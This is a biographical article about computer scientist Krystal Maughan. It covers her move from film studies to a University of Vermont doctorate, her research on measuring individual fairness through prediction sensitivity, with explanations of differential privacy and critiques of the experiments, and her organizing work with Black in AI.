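# Krystal Maughan: doctoral research at the University of Vermont and work with Black in AI

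## From film studies to a computer science doctorate, 2004–2020

Krystal Maughan is a computer scientist who trained first in film and began a doctorate at the University of Vermont in 2019. Her early research there dealt with the fairness of software that makes decisions about people. Many fairness tests compare averages for whole groups, which can hide bad treatment of one person. Maughan and her adviser, Joseph Near, worked on ways to measure fairness one prediction at a time. She later moved to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to protect ordinary computers against attacks by quantum computers. She has also helped organize Black in AI, a group that has worked since 2017 to increase the presence of Black people in artificial intelligence research.

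### Film, community college and open source

Maughan studied cinema at Ithaca College in New York State from 2004 to 2008, with one semester at Cornell University, and graduated with a bachelor of fine arts and an award for the best such degree in her major. Between 2015 and 2019 she took courses in C++, data structures, algorithms, discrete mathematics and programming languages at Glendale Community College in California. These details come from a résumé she wrote in about mid-2019, and much of her history up to 2020 rests on that document and its later versions. Outside pages confirm her Summer of Code project and her place at Vermont, and a career profile, The Org's *Krystal Maughan*, lists the fine arts degree from Ithaca. Her own résumés are the source for the Glendale courses and her work for Mozilla, Apple, Mercury and Autodesk.

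From 2016, grants also paid for her to attend developer conferences, several of which focused on functional programming, a style that builds software from functions that return new values instead of altering stored ones. Her first substantial project involved Haskell, one of the purest functional languages. In 2018 she won a place in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software for a few months. Haskell.org, the language's community organization, accepted 17 projects that year, and 15 succeeded. Van der Jeugt (2018), in *Haskell.org GSoC results for 2018*, counts hers among the successes, though he adds that things "got off to a slow start".

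The project was a set of debugging tools for CodeWorld, a website where students learn to program by making drawings, animations and games. Chris Smith of Google and Gabriel Gonzalez of Awake Security mentored her. Her tools let a student run an animation in slow motion or fast-forward, zoom in and scroll around. In an interactive program, changing `activityOf` to `debugActivityOf` also lets the student go backward and step through everything that has happened so far. Haskell suits rewinding because each step of a program produces a new state and leaves the old one intact.

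Maughan (2018) announced the result on CodeWorld's mailing list in *My Google Summer of Code story*, and Smith replied that it was "a game-changer for exploring and understanding programs built with CodeWorld". Smith was her mentor, so his praise needs some discounting, but the tools did become part of the software. Four months later, in *Summer of Code projects*, Smith (2018) listed the "time-traveling debugger" as her contribution, next to an inspection tool that another student, Eric Roberts, had built the year before.

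Also in 2018, she took part in Increasing Rust's Reach, a program for newcomers to Rust, a language for writing fast low-level software. Nichols (2017) had started it as an experiment. The Rust community wanted to attract people who would not normally do systems programming, and Nichols saw that its existing members could not achieve this alone. Maughan worked with Aaron Power and Ed Page on predicates, small true-or-false checks that programmers combine when they test command-line tools.

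Her interests at this point were in programming languages. On her blog that July, Maughan (2018), in *Wednesday July 18th*, wrote, "I think about types and languages and compilers a lot". She volunteered at three of the field's main research conferences that year and attended mentoring workshops at two of them. In 2019 she did two internships, writing code for security and cloud systems at Apple in the spring and a back-end application in Haskell in the summer for Mercury, a financial start-up that had not yet launched publicly. Well before she changed fields in 2021, she was also attending mathematics meetings, including a number theory conference at Cornell and workshops on algebraic geometry in Berkeley.

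### The first year at Vermont

Maughan entered the doctoral program in the autumn of 2019 and joined the PLAID laboratory (Programming Languages, Information security and Data privacy), which combined the fields she went there to study. Her research advisers were Joseph Near and David Darais. Near, then an assistant professor with a doctorate from MIT, works on data privacy, security and programming languages. Darais, whose doctorate is from the University of Maryland, works on tools for making critical software reliable. Darais soon left for the research company Galois, but he and Near kept working together. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the US government's guidance on differential privacy, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

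In her first semester she took Darais's course on software verification, in which students use the proof language Agda to show that programs behave as intended. She also took Near's course on data privacy and Josh Bongard's on computer-human interaction. According to her August 2019 résumé, she was to be a teaching assistant that autumn for Near's privacy course and a Matlab programming course. In the spring she took machine learning, began doctoral research with Near and Darais, and assisted in a web design course and in Near's course on building compilers in Haskell.

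She revised her résumé every few months, and the line at the top that states her research interests shows how they moved:

| Résumé | Stated research interests |
|---|---|
| About mid-2019 | Programming Languages, Data Privacy, Compilers, Neural Networks |
| August 2019 | Differential Privacy, Compilers, Neural Networks |
| January 2020 | Differential Privacy, Compilers, Neural Networks |
| March 2020 | Differential Privacy, Fairness, Machine Learning |
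| May 2020 | Differential Privacy, Fairness, Neural Networks |

Maughan dropped programming languages from her listed research interests in the summer before she arrived at the University of Vermont. She kept compilers until early 2020, when Maughan (2020) replaced them with fairness, although she was teaching in a compiler course at the time. The change was one of emphasis, since neural networks had been on the list from the start. In early March she still gave verification as one of her areas within the doctorate, but three weeks later Maughan (2020) had replaced it with machine learning. An outside profile, Career Girls' *Krystal Maughan*, also presents her as a student of differential privacy and machine learning. In it, she recommends machine learning to girls because data and computers can help to solve problems in their own communities.

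### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output of an analysis changes little when one person's data is added or removed. Near and Darais worked with Katie Boeckl of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the institute's *Differential Privacy for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, which explains why this guarantee is needed. It begins with two questions: how many people live in Vermont, and how many people named Joe Near live there? An analyst should be able to learn the answer to the first but not the second. Deleting names from the records does not achieve this, because an attacker can match the remaining details against another database. Releasing only totals and averages also fails when the groups are small, and attacks sometimes work even on larger groups.

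The formal definition concerns a randomized analysis M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

Under this rule, no result may be much more likely with a given person's data than without it, and the parameter ε sets the limit. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that has a 50 percent chance of appearing without Joe's record has at most about a 55 percent chance with it. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so the guarantee is far weaker. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on anyone's data, which makes it perfectly private but useless. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the rule also prevents a result from becoming much less likely when Joe's record is added.

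An analyst usually meets the definition by adding random noise to the true answer, and the amount of noise depends on the function's sensitivity. For a function f that returns a number, the sensitivity Δf is the largest possible value of |f(D) − f(D′)|, the most that one person's data can change the answer. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so every count has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes can have a much higher sensitivity, since one very rich resident could change it by millions.

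The standard method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to Δf/ε. With scale b, the curve's height at distance x from its peak is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). One person's data moves the peak by at most Δf, so it changes the height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δf/b). Setting b = Δf/ε makes that factor e^ε, the most the definition allows.

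For a count at ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the published figure differs from the true count by 10 people on average. That error is negligible for Vermont's population of roughly 640,000, but it obscures the number of people named Joe Near, which may be 1. Darais and Near point out in NIST's *Counting Queries* that this effect is intended, since a query about one person should return a useless answer. An analyst who runs the same query three times gets three different noisy answers and uses 3ε in total. Someone could otherwise repeat a query often enough to average the noise away, so systems typically set a privacy budget and refuse further queries once it runs out.

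All this depends on calculating the sensitivity correctly, which is not easy for an arbitrary program. Programming language research can help. UVM PLAID has published Duet, a programming language for differential privacy written in Haskell. Its type checker inspects a program before it runs and calculates a limit on how much privacy loss the program can cause. This work connected privacy to types, compilers and Haskell, which Maughan already liked.

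### Fairness to a group and to a person

Fairness research starts from protected attributes, which are features such as sex or race that identify groups that should not be discriminated against. Deleting these attributes from the data seldom prevents discrimination, because a model can often infer them from other details, such as a first name or postal code. Researchers therefore test the model's behavior. Group fairness requires similar averages across groups, so that men and women, for example, receive favorable predictions at similar rates. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar predictions.

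A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Take an invented lender with 200 applicants who differ, for simplicity, only in sex and income:

| Yearly income | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 50 | 30 |
| $40,000 to $49,999 | 20 | 20 |
| Under $40,000 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose the model approves women who earn at least $50,000 and men who earn at least $40,000. It then approves 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men, so an auditor who checks only group fairness finds nothing wrong. But the model refuses a woman who earns $45,000 and approves a man who differs from her only in sex. The same happens to all 20 women in the middle band.

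The obvious repair, a single cutoff of $40,000 for everyone, gives people with equal incomes equal treatment, but the model then approves 70 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men, so it fails the group test. When the groups differ in the feature that drives the decision, the two requirements can conflict, and somebody has to choose between them.

Individual fairness is harder to apply to real applicants than in the example, which compares people only by income. Real applicants also differ in debts, work history and much else, and someone must decide which differences make two people dissimilar. Some of those features may reflect past discrimination. Group rates are far easier to compute because they require only a count of decisions in each group.

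Privacy and individual fairness are mathematically similar. Differential privacy limits how much an output can change when one person's record is added to or removed from the data. In the lending case, the complaint is that the output changes too much when only the applicant's sex changes. A researcher who knows how to bound sensitivity for privacy is therefore better prepared to do so for fairness.

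### The Amazon award and the summer of 2020

Near had proposed a fairness project of this kind to Amazon by the end of Maughan's first weeks at Vermont. Amazon Science's *2019 Amazon Research Awards CFP launch announcement* set a proposal deadline of October 4, 2019, and named fairness in artificial intelligence as one of 11 areas. The money went to the researcher's university as an unrestricted gift, so Amazon kept no rights in the results. Near was one of 51 winners, who were notified in the spring of 2020. Amazon Science's *2019 Amazon Research Awards recipients announcement* lists his project as "Provable Fairness for Deep Learning via Automatic Differentiation". Awards that year averaged $72,000 in cash and $15,000 in computing credits, and Amazon meant each to support one or two graduate students or postdoctoral researchers for a year.

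Automatic differentiation makes it practical to train neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple functions, and software can use the chain rule of calculus to find how much the output changes when each of the network's weights changes slightly. Training uses these results to adjust the weights. The same calculation can be done for an input, including one that records a protected attribute, so it can help show how much a particular prediction depends on that attribute.

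In a later CV, Maughan says this award funded her research assistantship with Near on fairness and privacy from 2019 to 2021. She gives the award's term as 2020 to 2022 and lists Darais as a second lead investigator, while Amazon names only Near. Fairness moved to the top of her résumé in March 2020, about when Amazon notified the winners, so the project probably explains much of the shift.

She interned remotely that summer at Autodesk, the design software company, on a fellowship from Code2040, a nonprofit that supports Black and Latino people in technology. In January, Maughan had expected to work at the company's Pier 9 site in San Francisco. By that summer she was also reviewing travel-grant applications for Black in AI, and before the end of the year she and Near presented their first paper on individual fairness in neural networks.

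## Measuring whether a single prediction is fair, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, Maughan, Near and Ivoline Ngong developed a measure called prediction sensitivity, which estimates how strongly a single prediction depends on a person's protected status. Maughan and Near wrote the first of the three papers on it. Ngong joined for the second, while she was at Konya Technical University in Turkey, and contributed equally with Maughan to the third. By June 2022, Ngong was a first-year doctoral student at Vermont. Amazon's award to Near helped pay for the work. All three papers include thanks to David Darais and Kristin Mills for their contributions.

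### The slope of a prediction

Suppose a neural network F takes a list of facts about a person, x, and returns the probability that this person has a high income. One entry in the list, a, is the protected attribute. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, define prediction sensitivity as the size of the derivative with respect to that entry:

|∂F/∂a|

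If the value is zero, a tiny change in a doesn't change the prediction. If it is large, the prediction changes steeply. Automatic differentiation makes the value quick to compute, so a monitor could calculate it for every prediction. The name comes from function sensitivity in differential privacy, which is a worst case over all datasets. A derivative describes only one point, however, and Maughan and Near note that their measure gives no upper bound.

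A derivative is also an odd tool for an attribute with two values, such as recorded sex, because it measures the effect of a tiny change and the attribute can't change by a tiny amount. An auditor can instead switch the value and run the model again. The derivative is a good substitute for this test only if the prediction changes fairly steadily between the two values.

Maughan and Near tried the measure on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a small network with two hidden layers and did nothing to make it fair. Its statistical parity, normally the women's rate of high-income predictions minus the men's, was −0.04. Its disparate impact, the women's rate divided by the men's, was 0.53. These figures imply that the model predicted a high income for roughly 8 or 9 percent of the men and about half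 that share of the women. The difference looks small only because the model seldom predicted a high income for anyone.

They then computed the sensitivity of the predictions to each of 14 features. Education and occupation scored high, as one would expect, and sex and race also had a clear influence. "Relationship" had the highest average, and its values, such as husband and wife, can stand in for sex. The main weakness of the measure is that a model could ignore the sex column, infer sex from "relationship", and still get a sensitivity of zero to sex.

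To test its practical use, Maughan and Near built a simple monitor that discarded every prediction whose sensitivity to sex exceeded a threshold, then measured group fairness on the rest. The lower they set the threshold, the better the group scores became. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model on one dataset and did not measure the monitor's effect on accuracy. A lender or employer also cannot discard applicants, so it would need another way to decide those cases. Thresholds do not carry over between models, because a sensitivity of 0.1 can be low for one network and high for another.

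Maughan and Near presented the paper at a 2020 workshop on Mechanism Design for Social Good. They called the results preliminary and listed proxies and uneven slopes as problems for later work.

### The worst case nearby

The slope can be gentle at one exact point and steep right beside it. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, deal with this by making n copies of the input, adding a little random noise to each, and keeping the largest result:

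max over i = 1, …, n of |∂F/∂a| at the point x + noiseᵢ

Ngong and her co-authors adapted the idea from SmoothGrad, a method for finding which pixels matter to an image classifier. SmoothGrad averages over the noisy copies, but they took the maximum because they wanted the worst case in the neighborhood. With dozens of features, a limited number of copies can easily miss the point where the prediction changes fastest, and someone has to choose how large the noise should be.

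To test the measure, they needed to know which predictions were unfair, but no dataset records that. So they trained two versions of each network, one normally and the other with a method that pushes its predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. They labeled a prediction "fair" if the two versions agreed and "unfair" if they disagreed. They kept the quotation marks throughout the paper because the labels depend on the training method and are only a crude substitute for the truth.

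Besides Adult, they used COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal justice records from which a model predicts who will reoffend. With the simpler of two network designs, the versions' predictions differed for 1,015 of the 6,188 people in the Adult test set (16 percent) and 381 of the 1,235 in COMPAS (31 percent).

Average sensitivity was higher for "unfair" predictions on both datasets, but on COMPAS the two distributions looked much alike. Smoothing changed little. Ngong and colleagues found the measure's accuracy "fairly modest" when they used it to sort "fair" predictions from "unfair" ones. Even after fairness training, a cluster of Adult predictions from the convolutional network, the more complex design, had high sensitivity. The model may still have treated some people unfairly even though its group averages had improved, but the labels were too crude to confirm this.

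The paper also warns against automated use of the measure, because a formal score could lend a "scientific veneer" to unfair decisions. It recommends the measure only as an aid to human auditors.

### A second model to catch proxies

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, addressed the proxy problem by adding a second network, A, which learns to predict a person's protected status from the other facts about them and from the protected attribute itself where the data includes it. The new measure is

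PS(x) = |∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives with one entry per feature. The bars take the absolute value of each entry, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A feature adds to the total only if it both helps reveal the person's group and affects the prediction.

Take an invented hiring model with three features: sex, length of career breaks, and a test score. Suppose that for one applicant ∇A = (0.6, 0.3, 0) and ∇F = (0, 0.5, 0.9). The model ignores sex, so the 2020 measure is 0. The new one is

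0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.15

All of it comes from career breaks, which act as a proxy for sex. The test score has the most influence on the prediction but adds nothing, because it contains no information about sex. Developers need people's protected status to train A but not afterward, which is useful to a company that may not ask applicants for their race.

The 2022 paper also changed the target from individual fairness in general to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with features x and group a,

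Pr[Ŷ(a) = y | x, a] = Pr[Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a]

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this same person would have received as a member of a′. Group membership may affect other features, and these have to change too. If women take longer career breaks because they are women, the imagined man needs a shorter one. Checking this normally takes a causal model of which features depend on which, and auditors rarely have one.

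FlipTest, which Emily Black, Samuel Yeom and Matt Fredrikson published in 2020, does not need a causal model. It trains a generative network to turn each woman in the data into a comparable man, or the reverse, and runs both through the classifier. The people whose predictions change form the "flipset". Auditors use FlipTest before a model goes into service. Maughan and colleagues wanted to check every live prediction, including those for kinds of people missing from the training data. Their monitor compares each score with the average on test data and raises an alarm if the score is much higher. An expert then takes over, or the system falls back on a default decision. This approach is more automated than the 2020 warning would suggest.

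The second network learns correlations, which need not be causal. If a feature happens to correlate with sex but does not depend on it, the score rises even though the counterfactual prediction would be the same. Maughan and colleagues accept these false positives in return for a measure that, they say, will produce no false negatives as long as A correctly captures the correlations. They also need the gradients of both networks to be smooth enough to describe each feature's influence.

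Those conditions are harder to meet than they sound. The classifiers in the paper end in a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1, and A had a similar design. The slope of a sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is its output, so it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When A is almost certain of someone's sex, its gradient can nearly vanish, and the score with it. So even a network that captures the correlations very well can still miss a prediction that depends heavily on sex.

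### Match sets and the results

The researchers first tested the measure on artificial data with two features and a positive or negative label. In the unbiased version, they assigned gender at random. In the biased version, women made up 25 percent of people with a positive label and 75 percent of those with a negative one. The researchers trained the classifier F on the biased data and a comparison model on the unbiased data. People who received the same prediction from both models formed the "match set", and differing predictions counted as probable violations of counterfactual fairness.

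A good measure should give higher scores to people outside the match set. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person outside the set scores higher than a randomly chosen person inside it, so 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Because training is partly random, the researchers ran 30 trials. On the artificial data, the measure separated the two groups well.

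For real data they had no unbiased version, so they made a substitute. They added a copy of every person in the training data with the protected attribute reversed and the label unchanged, and trained the comparison model on the doubled set. These are the average AUCs on the original test data, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC after 10 epochs | AUC after 40 epochs |
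|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Adult, race | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 79.2% | 74.8% |

All of these beat chance, but they do not support the paper's statement that the measure is "highly predictive" in every case. At 70 percent, the measure ranks the wrong person higher three times in ten. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 predictions are unfair and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags half of the unfair predictions will also flag about 23 percent of the fair ones. The result is 50 correct flags and about 200 false ones. The Adult results also varied a great deal from trial to trial. The paper's table gives spreads of 0.15 and 0.19 for Adult after 40 epochs, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for COMPAS.

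Maughan and colleagues suggest two reasons why real data gave worse results than artificial data: the bias may be milder and so harder to detect, or the match sets may be wrong. The second possibility matters more because reversing a person's recorded sex doesn't change their job category, so the comparison model learns to ignore the sex column but can still discriminate through the job. If both models score a woman lower because of her job, she lands in the match set, and the experiment counts it as a mistake if prediction sensitivity flags her. The artificial data has a similar gap, since gender there has no effect on the other two features. Both experiments therefore mainly test whether the measure detects direct use of the protected attribute, and they provide little evidence about proxies, which were the reason for adding A.

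Part of the AUC may also come from detecting predictions near the cutoff, whether or not they are fair. Two separately trained networks tend to disagree about people near the cutoff, and a sigmoid is steepest there, so the derivatives tend to be large for the same people. A comparison with a simpler score, such as how close each prediction is to 50 percent, would help settle this, but the paper does not include one.

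In a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ngong, Maughan and Near (2022) acknowledged that a proper test needs the truth about both a real situation and its counterfactual, which is almost never available. They said they had to make "major assumptions about the world" to run the experiments at all.

The method is also limited because computing these gradients requires access to the inside of the classifier, which journalists, researchers and other outside auditors don't have. The company that built the model has to run the check on itself, and Ngong and colleagues concede that it may have little incentive to do so. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer monitor that needs no gradients. It checks a model's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when two similar people have received dissimilar results.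 To use it, an outsider would still have to see the stream of decisions and define which people are similar.

### Publication and later methods

The full 2022 paper is marked "Manuscript submitted to ACM" (the Association for Computing Machinery), but it does not seem to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) presented a version, *Continual Audit of Individual Fairness in Deployed Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, as a poster at that year's EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. In it they returned to individual fairness, replacing A's gradient with a set of weights that expresses which differences between people matter. They said they had proved that the measure is an upper bound on individual fairness, but the poster does not include the proof. A slope at one point can bound what happens to a very different person only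 if the slope changes slowly, and the poster gives estimates of this from 10 runs, not a guarantee.

The clearest successor comes from natural language processing. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, say that they extend the concept in the two 2020 papers. Most of them worked at Amazon's Alexa division. Their measure is

P = wᵀJv

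where J is a table of the absolute derivatives of each output with respect to each input, w weights the outputs and v weights the inputs. If v puts all its weight on the protected attribute, P is close to the measure of 2020. Text seldom has such an entry, so they also took v from a second model that predicts gender, much as the Vermont group did. In their data that model reacted to "she" and "her", but also to words such as "architecture".

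Krishna and colleagues published their work at ACL, a leading conference in the field. They had an advantage over the Vermont experiments because they compared their measure with human judgment. Crowd workers looked at 900 misclassified biographies with predicted occupations and 900 misclassified Wikipedia comments with predicted toxicity, and said whether each prediction seemed biased. The best version of the measure had a correlation with their answers of 0.441 for biographies and 0.374 for comments. A counterfactual baseline, which swaps gendered words and compares the predictions, reached 0.326 and 0.214. The workers agreed with one another only moderately, so no measure could have matched them closely. For biographies, the correlation was 0.206 with equal weights on all words and 0.397 with weights from the gender model, which is better evidence for the second model than anything in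 the Vermont paper.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a very similar approach at Borealis AI in *fAux*. They also compare the gradient of a classifier with that of a model that predicts the protected attribute, but keep the plus and minus signs. Suppose two features give ∇A = (0.3, 0.3) and ∇F = (0.5, −0.5). The Vermont formula gives 0.3, while fAux gives 0, because the effects cancel if both features change together. Keeping the signs can prevent a false alarm when the features do change together, but it can hide a problem when they don't. Castiglione and colleagues also criticize methods such as FlipTest because the people these methods generate may be unlike anyone in the real data.

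### Auditing with scarce or private data

All these methods need protected data at some stage, and many companies have little of it. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6 percent of its US members. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates probabilities for the rest from surnames and locations. One team holds the estimates and another holds the results of the system under test. They combine the two under encryption and decrypt only group totals. The company found low bias in two ranking systems, but imprecise estimates pull measured gaps toward zero, so some bias could escape notice. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) proposes that outside auditors generate artificial records with differential privacy and then delete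 the real ones. Yuan and Wang consider the artificial data a good approximation, but for one model on Adult, the gap between the sexes in high-income predictions was 0.1933 on real data and only 0.0114 on artificial data, so an auditor with only the artificial records would have missed most of it.

Continual monitoring has meanwhile become an active field, mostly for group fairness. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates a running estimate of a system's bias in less than a millisecond per decision and doesn't require knowledge of the system's internal model. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that early alerts can substantially reduce the number of decisions an unfair system makes, though some people are harmed before the evidence is strong enough to trigger an alert. *FairMon* (2026) adds a graphical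 tool that lets an auditor edit the fairness rule and watch the values change over time, with COMPAS as its example.

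## Organizing with Black in AI and speaking about bias and access, from 2019

While Maughan studied whether software treats people fairly, she also volunteered for groups that try to widen the range of people who build it, mostly for Black in AI. She first met its members in December 2019, as a student on a travel grant, and a year later she was helping to run its main event.

### How Black in AI began

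In 2016 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Black in AI puts that year's attendance at 5,500, while the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* puts it at 8,500. Either way, about one attendee in a thousand was Black.

Gebru wrote to a few other Black researchers who shared her concern. Their email thread grew into a Facebook group and then into Black in AI, which she and Rediet Abebe founded in 2017. The organization held its first workshop at NeurIPS that year and became a registered nonprofit in 2018. By 2021 it had 3,800 members in more than 50 countries, and it now says its community has over 6,000 people.

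Black in AI's *Research Travel Grant Program* requires applicants to have a paper accepted at the workshop and to show financial need. The organization also mentors applicants to graduate school and has pressed universities to stop requiring the GRE, an admissions test that has a fee and that critics consider biased against disadvantaged students. *Education and Career Programs* lists research support for Black women who lead AI projects and a program that prepares doctoral students for postdoctoral work.

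The MacArthur Foundation reports that 13 Black students entered one doctoral cohort at Berkeley and that eight people in the cohort had gone through Black in AI's academic program. That share is striking, but students who seek out mentoring may be more likely to get in anyway. The foundation also has an interest in the group's success, having given it $460,000 between 2018 and 2020.

### From a travel grant to the organizing team

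In autumn 2020, Maughan appeared on *Episode 148* of iPhone Life's podcast for Apple users with Hassan Kane, who ran Black in AI's community programs. She said she had moved across the country to start at Vermont and felt "fairly isolated" in her first semester. NeurIPS then gave her free registration and a travel grant for its 2019 conference in Vancouver, where people kept telling her to go to the Black in AI events.

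The Black in AI (BAI) Affinity Workshop at NeurIPS had speakers from Tanzania, Nigeria, Ethiopia, North America and Ireland. The most important part for Maughan was meeting people like herself who had finished their doctorates and become professors. She decided to help other graduate students in the same way, and within two months she gave a talk called "Why Conferences Matter" to a data science group.

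Her best-documented role is as an organizer of the next year's workshop. NeurIPS's *Black in AI* lists her as one of twelve. The evidence for her other roles comes from her own records, mainly a CV that Maughan (2021) posted that September and a running list of activities on her blog, *Tuesday October 8th*.

| Date | Role at Black in AI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Reviewer of travel-grant applications for AAAI, another large AI conference | Maughan |
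| February 2020 | Chair of the lunch at AAAI | Maughan |
| July 2020 | Co-organizer of socials at ACL | Maughan |
| December 2020 | Organizer of the NeurIPS workshop, as logistics co-chair | NeurIPS, Maughan |
| From 2020 | Reviewer of papers for the workshop | Maughan |
| 2021 | Reviewer for the BlackAIR summer research grants | Maughan |

She also said in the podcast that "we" were reviewing applications to the mentoring program for future graduate students, and Kane mentioned that the two of them worked on admissions.

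The MacArthur Foundation describes her more loosely, as a "member". Her 2021 CV lists "Community Board, Black In AI" under memberships, from 2020 onward, and Black in AI's current leadership page does not name her among its directors, advisers, staff or former board members. The Community Board was therefore probably a volunteer group rather than the organization's governing body.

The 2020 workshop, the first that Black in AI held online, took place on December 7 and ran for more than ten hours. Muyinatu Bell spoke on deep learning for ultrasound images, and Sonia Guimarães on her efforts to diversify Brazilian research. George Boateng presented Kwame, a bilingual teaching assistant for online coding courses. The program also included mentoring roundtables and a poster session shared with other affinity groups. On the Friday, the organizers held speed networking, meditation sessions and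 a virtual dance party, which had become a tradition. Maughan later told the MacArthur Foundation about people from top technology companies "dancing to Afrobeats" and praised the "democratization" of it.

Going online also removed the need for visas. Kane said in the podcast that Black in AI paid for flights and hotels, yet researchers with accepted papers still missed the conference because they could not get visas. He estimated from memory that about a third of the visa applications had failed, and named Nigeria, Tanzania, South Africa, Trinidad and Brazil among the applicants' countries. He thought missing the conference had lasting effects because conversations at these meetings shape what the field works on for the next year or two. Maughan did not discuss visas in the interview, but she wrote on her blog that in January 2020 she had to turn down a place on a panel at FAccT, a conference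 on fairness and accountability in computing, because she could not sort out her visa in time.

Maughan seems to have had no organizing role at Black in AI after 2021, though she kept reviewing for its workshop. Her blog lists invitations to review every year from 2020 to 2023, and a CV from about 2024 lists the reviewing role as "2020-present".

Maughan then moved her organizing to ICLR, another major machine learning conference. In her July CV, Maughan (2022) lists diversity work there with R. Liu, including a workshop for first-time authors and opening remarks on broadening participation in research. For 2023, she, Liu and another collaborator added a track for "tiny papers", which she helped organize again in 2024. She also became a diversity co-chair of AISTATS 2024, a conference on AI and statistics, but she and her co-organizer stepped down over what she called "irreconcilable differences".

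### Isolation and the shortage of Black professors

When asked how well the field represents Black researchers, Maughan first talked about power, saying that Black people make up about 13 percent of the US population but a much smaller share of researchers and of leaders at companies that make AI. She added that many Black academics are adjuncts, who teach without the pay, benefits or security of a tenure-track post.

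She argued that this shortage sustains itself. Graduate school is hard for everyone, and a Black student may also arrive doubting that people like her belong there, which Maughan called identity threat. Black professors can ease that doubt. Where there are few of them, more Black students leave or never apply, so fewer become professors. She said research supports the benefit of Black faculty but did not name a study.

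She also quoted Chad Jenkins, a University of Michigan roboticist whose weekly online social she attended, as saying that isolation is the biggest hurdle for Black graduate students. Other members' accounts fit this. Kane was the only Black person in his research group at MIT and often wondered whether his presence mattered. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, now known for her audits of AI systems, told the MacArthur Foundation that she was thinking of leaving the field when she came across the 2017 workshop. These accounts show that a community can help, but they all come from people who stayed, so they can't show how many others leave or whether isolation is the main cause.

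Black in AI ran reading groups, and Maughan described one session where about 50 members discussed a paper on decolonial AI, which examines how colonial history shapes the technology. People also played music and read poetry. She considered this a form of self-care that helps people last through a long career.

She also wanted universities to change how they look for students. She said academia tends to reward people who are already on the right path, and she wished she had had the kind of guidance the mentoring program offers when she was applying.

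Her last argument was that a more varied field would study different problems, such as unequal medical care during the pandemic and languages from outside Europe, which get too little attention. Kane supported the point about languages by citing a recent paper on machine translation by about 50 African authors. He credited the paper with prompting a fund to offer grants for datasets in neglected languages.

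### Where bias enters

Kane did most of the talking about facial recognition. When the host, Donna Cleveland, asked Maughan to add something, she described bias as a series of errors that build on one another. People decide what data to collect, and may leave some groups out. Others then sort the data into categories that reflect their own view of the world. Her example was police reports that allow only "male" or "female". A model trained on such data makes more mistakes about the groups the data covers badly, and those mistakes affect people already at a disadvantage. Maughan had presented a poster on implicit bias in police records at Carnegie Mellon's AI for Social Good Symposium that year.

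Her main example was a man whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, which *The New York Times* had reported that June. Maughan and Near open their 2020 paper on prediction sensitivity with what appears to be the same case. The system had matched a blurry picture of a shoplifter to the wrong person, and it performed noticeably worse on people who were not white. They add that companies also use AI to hire and fire, so one bad prediction can leave somebody without a job or a loan and deepen poverty. They argue that colonialism and imperialism helped to shape today's society, so a model that learns from data about that society will automate its unfairness. They call this "inevitable", but must mean if nobody intervenes, since the rest of the paper proposes a way to do so. They also suggest that faulty systems could spread to less stable countries and feed mistrust and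 unrest there. This is their most speculative claim, and their experiments don't address it.

The paper covers problems with data in more detail than the interview does. If researchers pay for personal data, the poorest people may provide it only because they need the money. If a survey asks for revealing details, people who fear retaliation may refuse to answer, which leaves their group out of the results. A model can also treat a coincidence as a cause.

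The opening case does not fit the paper's method very well. The 2020 version of prediction sensitivity needs a column for race, which a photograph does not have, so it could not have detected the error that led to the arrest. The method suits loan or hiring records much better.

Kane pointed out that some civil rights advocates oppose collecting more images of Black faces to fix systems trained on too few, because a more accurate system would still be used to watch communities that the police already watch too closely. When Cleveland asked both guests what should happen next, Kane called for "thoughtful regulation", while Maughan explained why it is hard to protect privacy one company at a time.

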